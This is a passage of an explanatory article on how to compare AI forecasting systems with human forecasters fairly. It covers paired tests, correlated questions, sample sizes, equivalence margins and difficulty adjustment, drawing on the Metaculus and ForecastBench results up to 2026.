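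In spring the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions. The average score difference was still close to zero because many of the bots' wins were larger. The log score produces this pattern when one side is a little more confident and usually right, as the Pros were in the worked question above.

The result also depended on the type of question. The bot team averaged −2.5 on yes/no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numeric ones. Nearly two thirds of the shared questions were yes/no. With the same averages, a set split evenly between yes/no and numeric questions would have put the bots ahead by about half a point. These subsets are small, and only nine questions were multiple-choice, so the pattern may not recur with other questions.

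Individual rankings favoured the Pros more than the team result did. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places, and only two bots finished above the lowest-ranked Pro. In summer, Wilson reports, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. But Pros could confer, so their individual scores already include some benefit from teamwork. The ranking also adds up points, which penalises missed questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average in spring than six of the ten Pros, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average doesn't show whether it would have scored as well on the other 28.

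The size of the bot team mattered too. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. An evaluator who tried many team sizes and reported only the best score would again be selecting for luck, so evaluators should fix the size in advance, as Metaculus did with ten.

### Testing a paired difference

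The paired t-test needs only the differences. Let d be the average difference over n questions, and let s be the standard deviation of the differences from question to question. The standard error of the average is s/√n, and the test statistic is

t = d ÷ (s/√n).

If the two sides were equally good, t would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time in a large sample.

The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average gap of −1.25. With 99 questions, that distance is 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is 1.82 points. Multiplying it by √99 gives the spread of the differences on individual questions, s, which is about 18 points. That spread is more than 14 times the size of the average gap, and t is only −0.69.

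Wilson gives a p-value of 0.247 for the spring season and 0.935 for the summer. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two groups were equally good. The spring test was one-sided, counting only gaps in the Pros' favour, while the summer test was two-sided. A two-sided test for the spring would give about 0.49.

The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, either because there were fewer shared questions or because the two teams differed more on each. A two-sided p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the approximate interval in the table. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about −1.0 (interval −4.1 to 2.1).

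The spread is also a reason for some caution about the trend. In April–June 2025 it was about 42 points per question, more than twice the spring figure. Better bots would reduce the spread because their forecasts would be closer to the Pros', but so would more obvious questions, on which both teams would make nearly the same forecasts. Pairing controls for question difficulty within a season, but a 5-point gap can still mean different things in different seasons.

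### Forecasts and questions that aren't independent

The t-test assumes that the differences are independent, which is often false for a series of forecasts. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a version for this case, and people who verify weather and economic forecasts now use it widely. It also starts from the score differences, under whatever scoring rule the evaluator prefers, but it calculates the variance of their average as

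(c₀ + 2c₁ + 2c₂ + …) ÷ n.

Here c₀ is the variance of the differences, c₁ is the covariance between differences one step apart in time, c₂ is the covariance two steps apart, and so on up to a chosen limit. If the differences are independent, every term after c₀ is zero and the result is the ordinary t-test.

Suppose two services forecast two weeks ahead, once a week. Consecutive forecasts overlap by a week, so a surprise in that week affects both. If consecutive differences between the services' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and more distant ones are uncorrelated, the variance of the mean difference roughly doubles. Its standard error rises by about 41%, and a t-statistic of 2.4, which looked significant, falls to 1.7.

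The same problem arises if an AI system and a person both update their forecasts on one question every day for 100 days. That gives 100 differences but only one outcome. The simplest solution is to average the daily differences and count the question once.

Separate questions can be related as well. A sudden rise in the oil price may decide questions about petrol, inflation and airline shares, and a forecaster who missed it will do badly on all of them. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as

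n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 100 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 33. If the spring questions had been like this, the interval would have run from about −7.5 to 5. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions in the bots' own tournament, but in the comparison with Pros every question counts fully. An evaluator who suspects such groups can average the differences within each group and test the group averages.

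### Many entrants and many tests

A tournament with enough entrants will produce an impressive winner even if all are equally good. The 95% intervals for the ten best spring bots were about 8.5 points wide on average, which implies standard errors of a little over 2 points. If 173 equally skilled bots had independent errors of that size, the luckiest would score nearly 6 points above its true skill. That is more than the gap between the first and tenth bots' averages, so the order of the top ten is weak evidence of their relative skill.

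Testing many explanations causes the same problem. After the spring season, Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers on 33 features of their systems and tested whether each feature was associated with higher scores. Four had p-values below 0.05, but chance alone would produce one or two. None remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Even the strongest association, with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, could be a coincidence.

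Before comparing AI with people, an evaluator should name one AI system or one team as the main contender, ideally based on results from earlier questions. Any other entrant that beats the people can be a candidate for the next test.

### How many questions are enough

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

n = (2.8 × s ÷ gap)².

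The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With the spring spread of 18.15 points, confirming a gap of 1.25 would require (2.8 × 18.15 ÷ 1.25)², or roughly 1,700 questions. Collecting them would take more than five years at about 100 shared questions per season and three seasons a year, and the bots in the last season would have little in common with those in the first.

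The spring season was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 5 points or more. That was enough to rule out a gap like the one in 2025, but the season was far too small to show which team was slightly better.

*Foresight Arena* does a similar calculation for the Brier score. It uses a one-sided test and assumes that the two forecasts are 15 percentage points apart and that each question has an even chance of settling Yes.

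| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | about 350 |
| 0.01 | about 1,400 |
| 0.005 | about 5,600 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. Most disputes about the best AI systems and the best people concern differences of 0.01 or less, so a test with a hundred questions can't settle them.

### When a small gap counts as equality

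To support a claim that bots and Pros are equal, an evaluator has to show that any gap between them is too small to matter. A p-value of 0.935 doesn't show that, and it doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equal. A test on five questions would almost always find no significant difference, however badly one side forecast.

The usual method is to set an equivalence margin, the largest gap that the evaluator would regard as unimportant, before seeing the scores. The data support equivalence only if the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

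The 90% interval for spring runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so bots and Pros were equivalent within a margin of 5 points but not within 3. The summer interval runs from about −5.6 to 5, so the summer result doesn't show equivalence even within 5 points. Spring therefore gives stronger evidence of parity, although the summer average was closer to zero and the summer p-value was higher.

The margin depends on how people will use the forecasts. A gap of 5 points is the difference between giving the outcome 76% and 80%, which may not matter to a newspaper but could be expensive for a trading firm. If the teams really are equal and the spread stays at 18 points, a study would need about 310 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, and about 2,800 for the same chance of showing it within 1 point.

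Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know whether a cheap AI system forecasts nearly as well as expensive people. The evaluator then needs just the lower end of the interval, because it wouldn't matter if the AI system turned out to be better.

### What else should match

Two sides can answer identical questions under quite different conditions. The spring season shows how even a careful design leaves some differences.

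| Condition | What happened in the spring season | Side it may have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Pros had three days, while bots had an hour and a half | Pros |
| Latest news | All bots forecast just before closing, but a Pro could have stopped checking earlier | Bots |
| Teamwork | Pros could discuss each question, while the bots worked separately | Pros |
| Data entry | Bots submitted numeric forecasts by program, while Pros drew them on screen | Bots |

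Some Metaculus questions had only whole numbers as possible answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but were set up as if any value were possible. A program could get a higher score by putting all its probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers, without knowing anything more about Airbus, while people couldn't easily draw such a curve. Metaculus converted the questions when it noticed.

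Whether people should be allowed to work in teams depends on the claim being tested. Good Judgment points to randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals, and argues that people working alone are a poor test of what superforecasters can do. This is a good reason to let people confer when testing whether AI matches the best human forecasting. For the weaker claim that AI matches a skilled individual, AI should be compared with people who haven't read one another's forecasts. The same distinction applies to ForecastBench, whose superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024.

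People's use of AI is now the hardest condition to control. According to de Neufville, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. Unless the organisers forbid this, a 2026 comparison of people and AI may in fact compare people who use AI with AI alone. That comparison helps someone decide whether to keep people in the process, since a tie would suggest that they add little. It can't show how well people forecast on their own. Forbidding AI would test that, but few clients would now hire forecasters who work without it. The organisers should at least record which AI tools each person used.

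### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have done well against people in the Metaculus Cup, and Alexander cites their results as evidence that AI has caught up. De Neufville reports that Preseen's bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still in progress, bots held five of the top ten places, including first.

At that point, the bot laertes led the person in second place by only 40 points, 661 to 621. A single question can produce a gap that large if one forecaster gives the eventual outcome 90% throughout and the other gives it 60%. Laertes had ranked outside the top ten bots on the questions shared with the Pros in spring, so either it had improved or luck accounted for much of the difference.

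Rank in the Cup also depends on how many questions a forecaster answers and how early. According to Metaculus, tournament ranks are based on the sum of Peer scores, with zero for any question a forecaster skips. Each score is an average over the time a question is open, and the time before the first forecast counts as zero. A person whose forecasts would score 20 points over the full period, but who joins 40% of the way through, gets 12. A bot whose forecasts would score 15 points and that starts immediately gets 15. The rule applies to everyone and sensibly rewards early warning, but it means that a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

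Metaculus's own simple bots show how much participation affects the rankings. Its review *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives their places in three Cups.

| Cup | Among all entrants | Among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026 the bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those who took part regularly. Its rank is the same in both columns, so everyone who finished above it had answered most of the questions. These weren't the best bots, but any program that answers every question would look better when compared with all entrants than with regular participants.

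Cup entrants can also learn from one another. Many Metaculus tournaments hide the crowd's forecast at first, then reveal it, and Metaculus acknowledges that copying it gives decent scores. The Pros can't do this in their private tournament.

De Neufville compares the Cup results to exhibition matches, which seems right. The results are good evidence that the best bots can compete with strong people in an open contest. FutureEval is much better evidence about whose forecasts are more accurate, because it scores both sides' forecasts at the same moment and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

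### The Financial Times test on interest rates

The Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters beat the market and the AI system matched it. Harford (2026) likewise writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on rate decisions.

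The comparison used the same decisions for all three, so none had easier questions. But it covered only one topic and, because the Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, only 13 decisions from November 2024 to April 2026. Market prices usually give a good indication of the decision a week ahead, and in a test on 13 mostly predictable decisions, one surprise can easily change the result.

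The AI system's tie with the market is particularly weak evidence that it can forecast interest rates. According to its explanation for the April 2026 forecast, it relied heavily on market-based trackers, and in September 2025 it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from futures prices, as starting points. An AI system that stays close to the market price will score about the same as the market whether or not it could forecast interest rates without that price.

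The superforecasters and the AI system also had different information. The superforecasters forecast live, while the AI system was tested on past questions. This backtest included controls for the model's knowledge cutoff, and any remaining leakage of information from after the cutoff would have helped the AI system, so leakage can't explain why it failed to beat the market.

The case for the superforecasters is somewhat stronger, because their record is longer. Good Judgment's *Featured > Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss as finding that they had beaten the futures market in 2023 and 2024 and were still beating it. According to Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data*, they were 30% more accurate on average than futures in 2024–2025. A 30% improvement can be a tiny difference when the errors are small. If futures prices had implied a 95% probability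 for every decision that was taken, their Brier score would be 0.0025, and a forecaster could reduce that by 30% by saying about 96%.

Good Judgment's main example is from September 2025, when the superforecasters gave a Federal Reserve rate cut a 100% chance, the market's probability was in the low 90s, and the AI system's was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored best. But a forecast of 100% has a better expected Brier score than one of 90% only if the true chance is above 95%, and we can't tell from one cut whether it was. If the Federal Reserve had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have received the worst possible Brier score and a log score of minus infinity.

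## Adjust for difficulty when the question sets do not overlap

A paired comparison is impossible when two forecasters have no questions in common, and the newest AI systems have often answered none of the same questions as the best human forecasters. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, seven months after the superforecasters' only round on ForecastBench, so it answered none of their questions. Bastani and colleagues describe the comparison between them as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

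Raw scores are a poor substitute for difficulty-adjusted scores, even for tracking one group of forecasters over time. The average Baseline score of Metaculus's bots fell between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Metaculus believed that the bots had improved, and attributed the fall to its decision to ask more uncertain questions.

The choice of questions can easily affect scores more than the choice of forecaster. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) analysed 23,853 forecasts by 12 versions of AI forecasting systems on the same 400 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between systems for under 3%. All 12 came from one project's experiments, so a more varied group of forecasters would probably differ more.

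### Linking two question sets

An evaluator can estimate how much harder one set was if some forecaster answered both. Suppose people answered set 1, a new AI model answered set 2, and an old AI model answered both. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are as follows.

| Forecaster | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | |
| Old model | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| New model | | 0.13 |

The new model's raw score is 0.05 worse than the people's. But the old model scored 0.04 worse on set 2 than on set 1. If the old model's skill was the same both times, set 2 was harder by 0.04, and the new model would have scored about 0.09 on set 1, which is 0.01 worse than the people.

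Two paired comparisons give the same answer. People beat the old model by 0.04 on set 1, and the new model beat the old model by 0.03 on set 2, so people are 0.01 ahead of the new model. The adjustment is an indirect paired comparison, and it works only if the old model's score reflects difficulty equally well on both sets.

With many forecasters and questions, evaluators use a two-way fixed effects model:

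score of forecaster i on question j = μ + αᵢ + γⱼ + error.

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ is how much worse forecaster i is than the average forecaster, and γⱼ is how much worse people and machines tend to score on question j than on the average question. A computer finds the values that minimize the squared errors. Kevin Murphy describes a simple procedure that starts with a guess at the forecaster effects and estimates each question's effect from how much worse its forecasters scored than their own effects predict. It then re-estimates each forecaster's effect from the questions they answered, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

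The difficulty-adjusted Brier score is then

Brier score − estimated difficulty + average difficulty.

If the two sets in the example are the same size, set 1 is 0.02 easier than average and set 2 is 0.02 harder. The adjusted scores are 0.10 for the people, 0.14 for the old model and 0.11 for the new one.

The estimated difficulty includes luck, so it differs slightly from the q(1 − q) defined earlier. When an event with a 10% chance happens, nearly everyone scores badly, and the question's estimated difficulty rises. This is mostly an advantage, because an evaluator wants to remove bad luck that affected everyone.

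Adding the average difficulty shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the gap between two forecasters, but it does affect comparisons between dates because the average can change. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's published data, reports that the average difficulty of the benchmark's market questions rose by 37% in four months of 2026. An increase like that makes every adjusted score worse, so adjusted scores are comparable only if they were taken from the leaderboard on the same day.

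### Links that disagree

Kevin Murphy's results include a real case where the answer depends on which link is used. xAI's Grok 4.20 answered questions only from ForecastBench's round of 26 October 2025, and Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B only from the round of 9 November. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, Grok scored 70.5 and Foresight 69.3, a raw lead of 1.2 points for Grok. Three other forecasters covered both rounds: Cassi AI's system, Murphy's own agent (BLF), and a baseline without AI that uses market prices and base rates.

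| Link | 26 October | 9 November | Implied lead of Grok over Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 | 1.0 |
| Prices and base rates | 69.0 | 70.8 | 3.0 |
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 | 4.2 |

The November questions were slightly harder judging by Cassi's scores, but much easier judging by BLF's. The rounds were two weeks apart and had 200 questions each, so the disagreement probably comes from chance and from the systems' different strengths. Murphy also ran BLF as a backtest, months after Cassi had submitted its forecasts.

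A fixed effects model that weighted the three links equally would put Grok ahead by about 2.7 points, but it would not show the range behind that number, from 1.0 to 4.2. An evaluator can show it by leaving out one link at a time and reporting how much the result changes.

### When the linking model has aged

A language model's forecasts usually get worse as time passes after its training cutoff. The fixed effects model can't distinguish this from harder questions. Suppose that half of the old model's decline in the first example, 0.02, came from outdated knowledge. Then set 2 was only 0.02 harder, the new model would have scored 0.11 on set 1, and it trails the people by 0.03. The uncorrected estimate of 0.01 understates that gap by the 0.02 that came from outdated knowledge.

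ForecastBench limits this bias by excluding a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff, as Dominus explains. Similarly, Metaculus's leaderboard of AI models counts only the forecasts a model makes within a year of its first.

A one-year limit reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose each model gets worse by 0.01 a year, and four models link July 2024 to July 2026, each covering a different six months. Each link overstates the increase in difficulty by 0.005, so the newest model gets an undeserved advantage of 0.02. Using a hundred models for each link wouldn't reduce this bias if they all got worse at the same rate.

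The opposite bias is also possible. If a developer improves a system's search tool between the two sets, it will do better on set 2 for that reason, and the model will underestimate how hard set 2 was. A good link is therefore a system that stays the same but has current information, which is hard to arrange with a language model. A simple rule that recalculates base rates from the latest data comes closer, though the questions it does badly on may not be the ones an expert finds hard.

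### Chains of links

Dropping old models also makes the chain of comparisons longer. Any model that took part in the July 2024 round had a cutoff before then, so it leaves ForecastBench's estimates by July 2025. Any model that overlapped with it leaves by July 2026. Connecting the 2024 superforecasters to a model released in autumn 2026 through AI models alone therefore takes at least three intermediate models.

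Each paired comparison in the chain adds error. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives an upper limit on the error from each comparison. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard error of the difference between their average Brier scores on N shared questions is less than δ ÷ √N.

With a typical difference of 15 points and 200 questions, the standard error of one paired comparison is at most 0.0106. A chain with one linking model contains two paired comparisons, so its standard error could be as high as √2 × 0.0106, or 0.015. With three linking models there are four comparisons, and the limit is 0.021. In either case, a gap of 0.01 would be weak evidence of a real difference. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, but the bias from ageing grows in proportion to the number of links and may be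 the larger problem in a long chain.

ForecastBench has many models in each round, which reduces the random error. However, the formula accounts only for chance in how events turn out. The choice of questions adds further error if a linking model is strong on one set's topics and weak on the other's. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

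### Questions that are harder for one side

When every link is an AI model, the adjustment measures how much harder the questions became for AI models. The change might have been larger or smaller for people, and we can't determine which from the scores in the example. If the people in the example would have found set 2 only 0.01 harder than set 1, they would have scored 0.09 on it and been 0.04 ahead of the new model. If they would have found it 0.07 harder, they would have scored 0.15 and been 0.02 behind the new model.

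The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, where it helps to look up large amounts of data and work out base rates. ForecastBench gives its two kinds of question equal weight, so having more of one kind can't distort the result, but the topics within each kind can still change.

An evaluator can look for the problem on questions that both people and AI systems answered. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) proposes correlating the share of people who get each exam question right with the probability that a language model gives to the right answer. Correlating Brier scores in the same way would be misleading, because a surprising outcome makes everyone's score worse and so creates a correlation by itself. A better check for forecasts is whether the gap between people and AI varies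 with the type of question. In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison, the bots trailed the Pros on yes/no questions and led them on numeric ones. Those subsets were small, but if the pattern is real, one difficulty estimate can't be right for both groups.

### Using the market's error as the difficulty

ForecastBench doesn't need linking models for the market questions on its Tournament leaderboard, because each of them has a market or crowd forecast. It takes that forecast's squared error as the difficulty. If the market price is m, the adjusted score before adding the average difficulty is

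(f − o)² − (m − o)².

Suppose the market price is 70% and a forecaster says 60%. The adjusted score, which is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, is 0.16 − 0.09 = +0.07 if the question settles Yes and 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 if it settles No. The method compares each forecaster with the market on the same question. If f is the forecast, m is the market price and q is the true probability of Yes, both expected Brier scores include the unavoidable term q(1 − q). It cancels in the subtraction, so the expected adjusted score is (f − q)² − (m − q)².

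Unlike a language model, a market price is updated as news arrives, and its error on a question is final once the question settles. Dominus checked the difficulty estimates of 2,987 market questions over five days in August 2026. None changed on the Tournament leaderboard, but all changed on the Baseline leaderboard, where ForecastBench also uses fixed effects for market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses prices only for the Tournament systems because they have tools and can fairly be compared with an up-to-date price.

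The market's forecasts also have to be equally good on both sets. Suppose a person answers set 1, an AI system answers set 2, and each is off by 10 points on every question. If the market is off by 5 points on set 1, the person's expected adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.0025 = +0.0075. If the markets in set 2 are thinly traded and off by 15 points, the AI system's expected adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.0225 = −0.0125. The AI system looks 0.02 better, although both made errors of the same size.

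The date of the price also affects the comparison. Dominus found that, over 3,175 questions, the price on the day forecasts were due scored 0.0767, while the price ten days earlier scored 0.0843. An evaluator who used the later price for one set and the earlier price for the other would create a false gap of about 0.008.

Subtracting all of the market's error may also overcorrect. Across 423,396 forecasts, Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was 0.01 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.0067 worse. The figure would be 0.01 for someone who copies the market price and zero for someone who always says 50%. If the market scored 0.05 worse on set 2 than on set 1, an average forecaster would score about 0.034 worse, so the adjustment would make them look about 0.016 better on set 2. The bias seems smaller for strong forecasters. Dominus estimates that it worsened the superforecasters'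 adjusted score by only 0.0006.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, shows that combining the two methods does not change the ranking. Subtracting the market's error and then fitting a two-way model gives the same ranking as fitting the model to the raw Brier scores. The market's error is the same for everyone who answers a question, so it becomes part of the question effect.

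Where no market exists, a crowd's forecasts can serve as the baseline. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by different people, which accounts for questions getting easier as news arrives. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament that rescaled the Brier scores for each question and day to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. That puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, but it magnifies trivial differences on questions where everyone nearly agrees. With either method, a forecaster's score depends on how good the other forecasters are.

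### ForecastBench's simulation

Researchers can use a simulation to test which adjustment ranks forecasters most accurately, because they know the true ranking there but not in real data. Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger did this for ForecastBench in a 2025 technical report, *ForecastBench: An updated ranking methodology*. Dominus gives the rank correlations, where 1 means a method put the forecasters in exactly the right order.

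| Score | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (absolute version) | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The simulation assumed particular ways in which forecasters end up answering different questions. In some scenarios, they received questions whose difficulty for the market and difficulty for the forecasters differed by more than the median amount, and in others by less. These scenarios test an obvious weakness of the method, which is its reliance on the market's error as a measure of difficulty. The results apply to the real leaderboard only if real forecasters and questions resemble the simulated ones, including in how models age and in whether people and AI find the same questions hard.

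The results are good evidence for adjusting scores rather than comparing them raw, but a correlation of 0.91 across a whole field doesn't mean that the method can tell the top two forecasters apart. If a method ranked ten forecasters and swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, every position would be wrong but the correlation would still be 0.94. The institute's analysis of market questions also suggests some caution about the top places, because only about 70% of the forecasters in the top quarter kept their place there after 50 days of results.

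### Item response models

Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different papers. Their usual solution is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the properties of each question together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One whose ability is a point higher has an 88% chance if the discrimination is 2, but only a 62% chance if it is 0.5.

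Item response models mainly add discrimination, a measure of how well each question separates forecasters. The two-way model assumes that one forecaster leads another by the same amount on every question, which can't be true of near-certainties, where all good forecasters score close to zero. An item response model lets the lead vary and gives more weight to questions with high discrimination. According to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Prophet Arena uses such weights to reduce the influence of questions that hardly separate forecasters.

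Exam answers are right or wrong, though, while forecasts are probabilities. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the probability a model gives to the correct option as partial credit. This makes sense for exam questions, which have known answers, but it could reward false certainty in forecasts, as does scoring people by the average probability they gave to the actual outcome. *An IRT forecasting model* avoids this by linking item response theory to proper scoring rules, and it puts forecasters' expertise and the difficulty of events on the same scale.

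These models also need a lot of forecasters. Fitting one to 500 questions means estimating 500 difficulties and 500 discriminations, and the precision of those estimates depends mainly on how many different forecasters answered each question. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out that there are often few distinct language models relative to the number of questions, and that asking the same language model repeatedly doesn't add respondents. The same concern applies to a leaderboard with hundreds of entries if most of them are built on a few underlying language models.

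Even an item response model can't place the two question sets on a common scale unless at least one forecaster answered both or the evaluator makes a further assumption. Ageing AI systems and questions that are harder for AI systems than for people, or the reverse, also bias its estimates unless the evaluator adds terms for these effects and has the data to estimate them.

### When no adjustment is defensible

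If the two sets have no forecaster or reference forecast in common, an evaluator can't use the scores to separate difficulty from skill. In the fixed effects model, the evaluator could add 0.05 to the difficulty of every question in set 2, subtract 0.05 from the effect of everyone who answered it, and fit the scores exactly as well. The same is true for any other amount, so the scores are consistent with any gap in skill between the two sides.

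Software may still produce a ranking when the two question sets are unconnected. Kevin Murphy describes a version of the two-way model that treats question effects as random draws from a single distribution. When everyone answers every question, this version gives the same forecaster effects as the ordinary one. With two unconnected sets, using it amounts to assuming that the sets are equally hard on average, so the whole difference in scores counts as a difference between the forecasters. That would be reasonable if someone had assigned the questions at random, but not if one side forecast Senate races and the other forecast the questions that were on the markets in August.

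An adjustment can be too weak to use even when both question sets share a reference. The superforecasters' error was 0.015 lower than Polymarket's on the Senate races, assuming that Peltola won in Alaska, and the AIA Forecaster's error was 0.011 lower than the market's on its 64 live questions. If the market's error is used as the measure of difficulty, the superforecasters' lead over the AIA Forecaster falls from 0.014 to 0.004.

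That 0.004 is no basis for ranking them. If the superforecasters' probabilities typically differed from Polymarket's by 10 points, the standard error of their lead over the market could be as large as 0.025 with only 16 races. The outcomes of Senate races on the same day are also related, which makes the standard error larger. And there is no reason to think Polymarket's prices the day before an election are as close to the true chances as the prices of a mixture of other markets.

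In such cases the evaluator should report each side's score beside its own reference forecast and not rank the two sides. Ranking them would require new forecasts from both on shared questions. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Even a modest number of shared questions would allow a direct comparison with current AI systems, without relying on a chain of older models.

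## Judge a real claim: AI parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench". The claim compares AI systems of 2026 with people who forecast once, in July 2024, and answered different questions. As of 5 December 2026, the institute has not published any results from the autumn round it promised, so anyone judging the claim still has to rely on the 2024 round.

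### The record from 2024 to July 2026

ForecastBench has compared superforecasters with AI models on the same questions only once. In the July 2024 round, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 39 superforecasters and 17 language models on 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as a survey of 500 members of the public (0.121). The gap between the superforecasters and Claude was statistically significant (p < 0.001), so the superforecasters were clearly better than the models of that time.

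Comparisons between those superforecasters and newer models depend on the difficulty adjustment. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI entrant. The best AI scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported a gap of 0.017, with systems from xAI and Cassi AI tied for second place. The institute estimated when AI would catch up by extending the trend in a straight line.

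| Date of estimate | Measure | Estimated date of parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The two March estimates put the date two months apart only because the institute changed its scale, since a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. The intervals are about two years wide, and they depend on the assumption that progress follows a straight line.

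In October 2025 the institute also estimated separate parity dates for market questions (March 2026) and dataset questions (June 2026). Both are earlier than the overall date, even though the overall score is an average of the two. This is probably because different models led on each kind of question, GPT-4.5 on market questions and o3 on dataset questions, while overall parity requires one system that is good at both.

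Other people expected AI to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

The July announcement came earlier than most of these estimates. The institute tested whether the leading systems were as accurate as the superforecasters and reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, none of which is low enough to reject equal accuracy. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

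Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions. Early leads don't always last. Good Judgment reported that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March 2026 but only one in April, after more questions had settled. The institute considers the early rankings fairly robust, based on its own analysis of how much they change.

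The announcement was more cautious than many retellings of it. It included the caveats that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that scores could shift as more questions settled, and that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. It described the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

### How to read the Brier Index

The Brier Index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. In March 2026 the superforecasters had an overall index of 70.6 and the best AI systems had 67.9. An index of 70.6 doesn't mean that 70.6% of the forecasts were right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't favours the right answer every time, but has an index of only 51.

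The index isn't strictly proper, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in March 2026 after first writing that it was. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. On a single question, reporting 70% gives an index of 70 if the event happens and 30 if it doesn't, or 58 on average. Reporting 100% gives 100 or 0, or 70 on average, so exaggerating raises the forecaster's expected score.

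The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. Over many questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving yes, always saying 70% gives a Brier score of 0.21 and an index of 54, while always saying 100% gives a Brier score of 0.30 and an index of 45. Kučinskas and colleagues found that with ten independent questions, the best forecast to report was already very close to the honest one.

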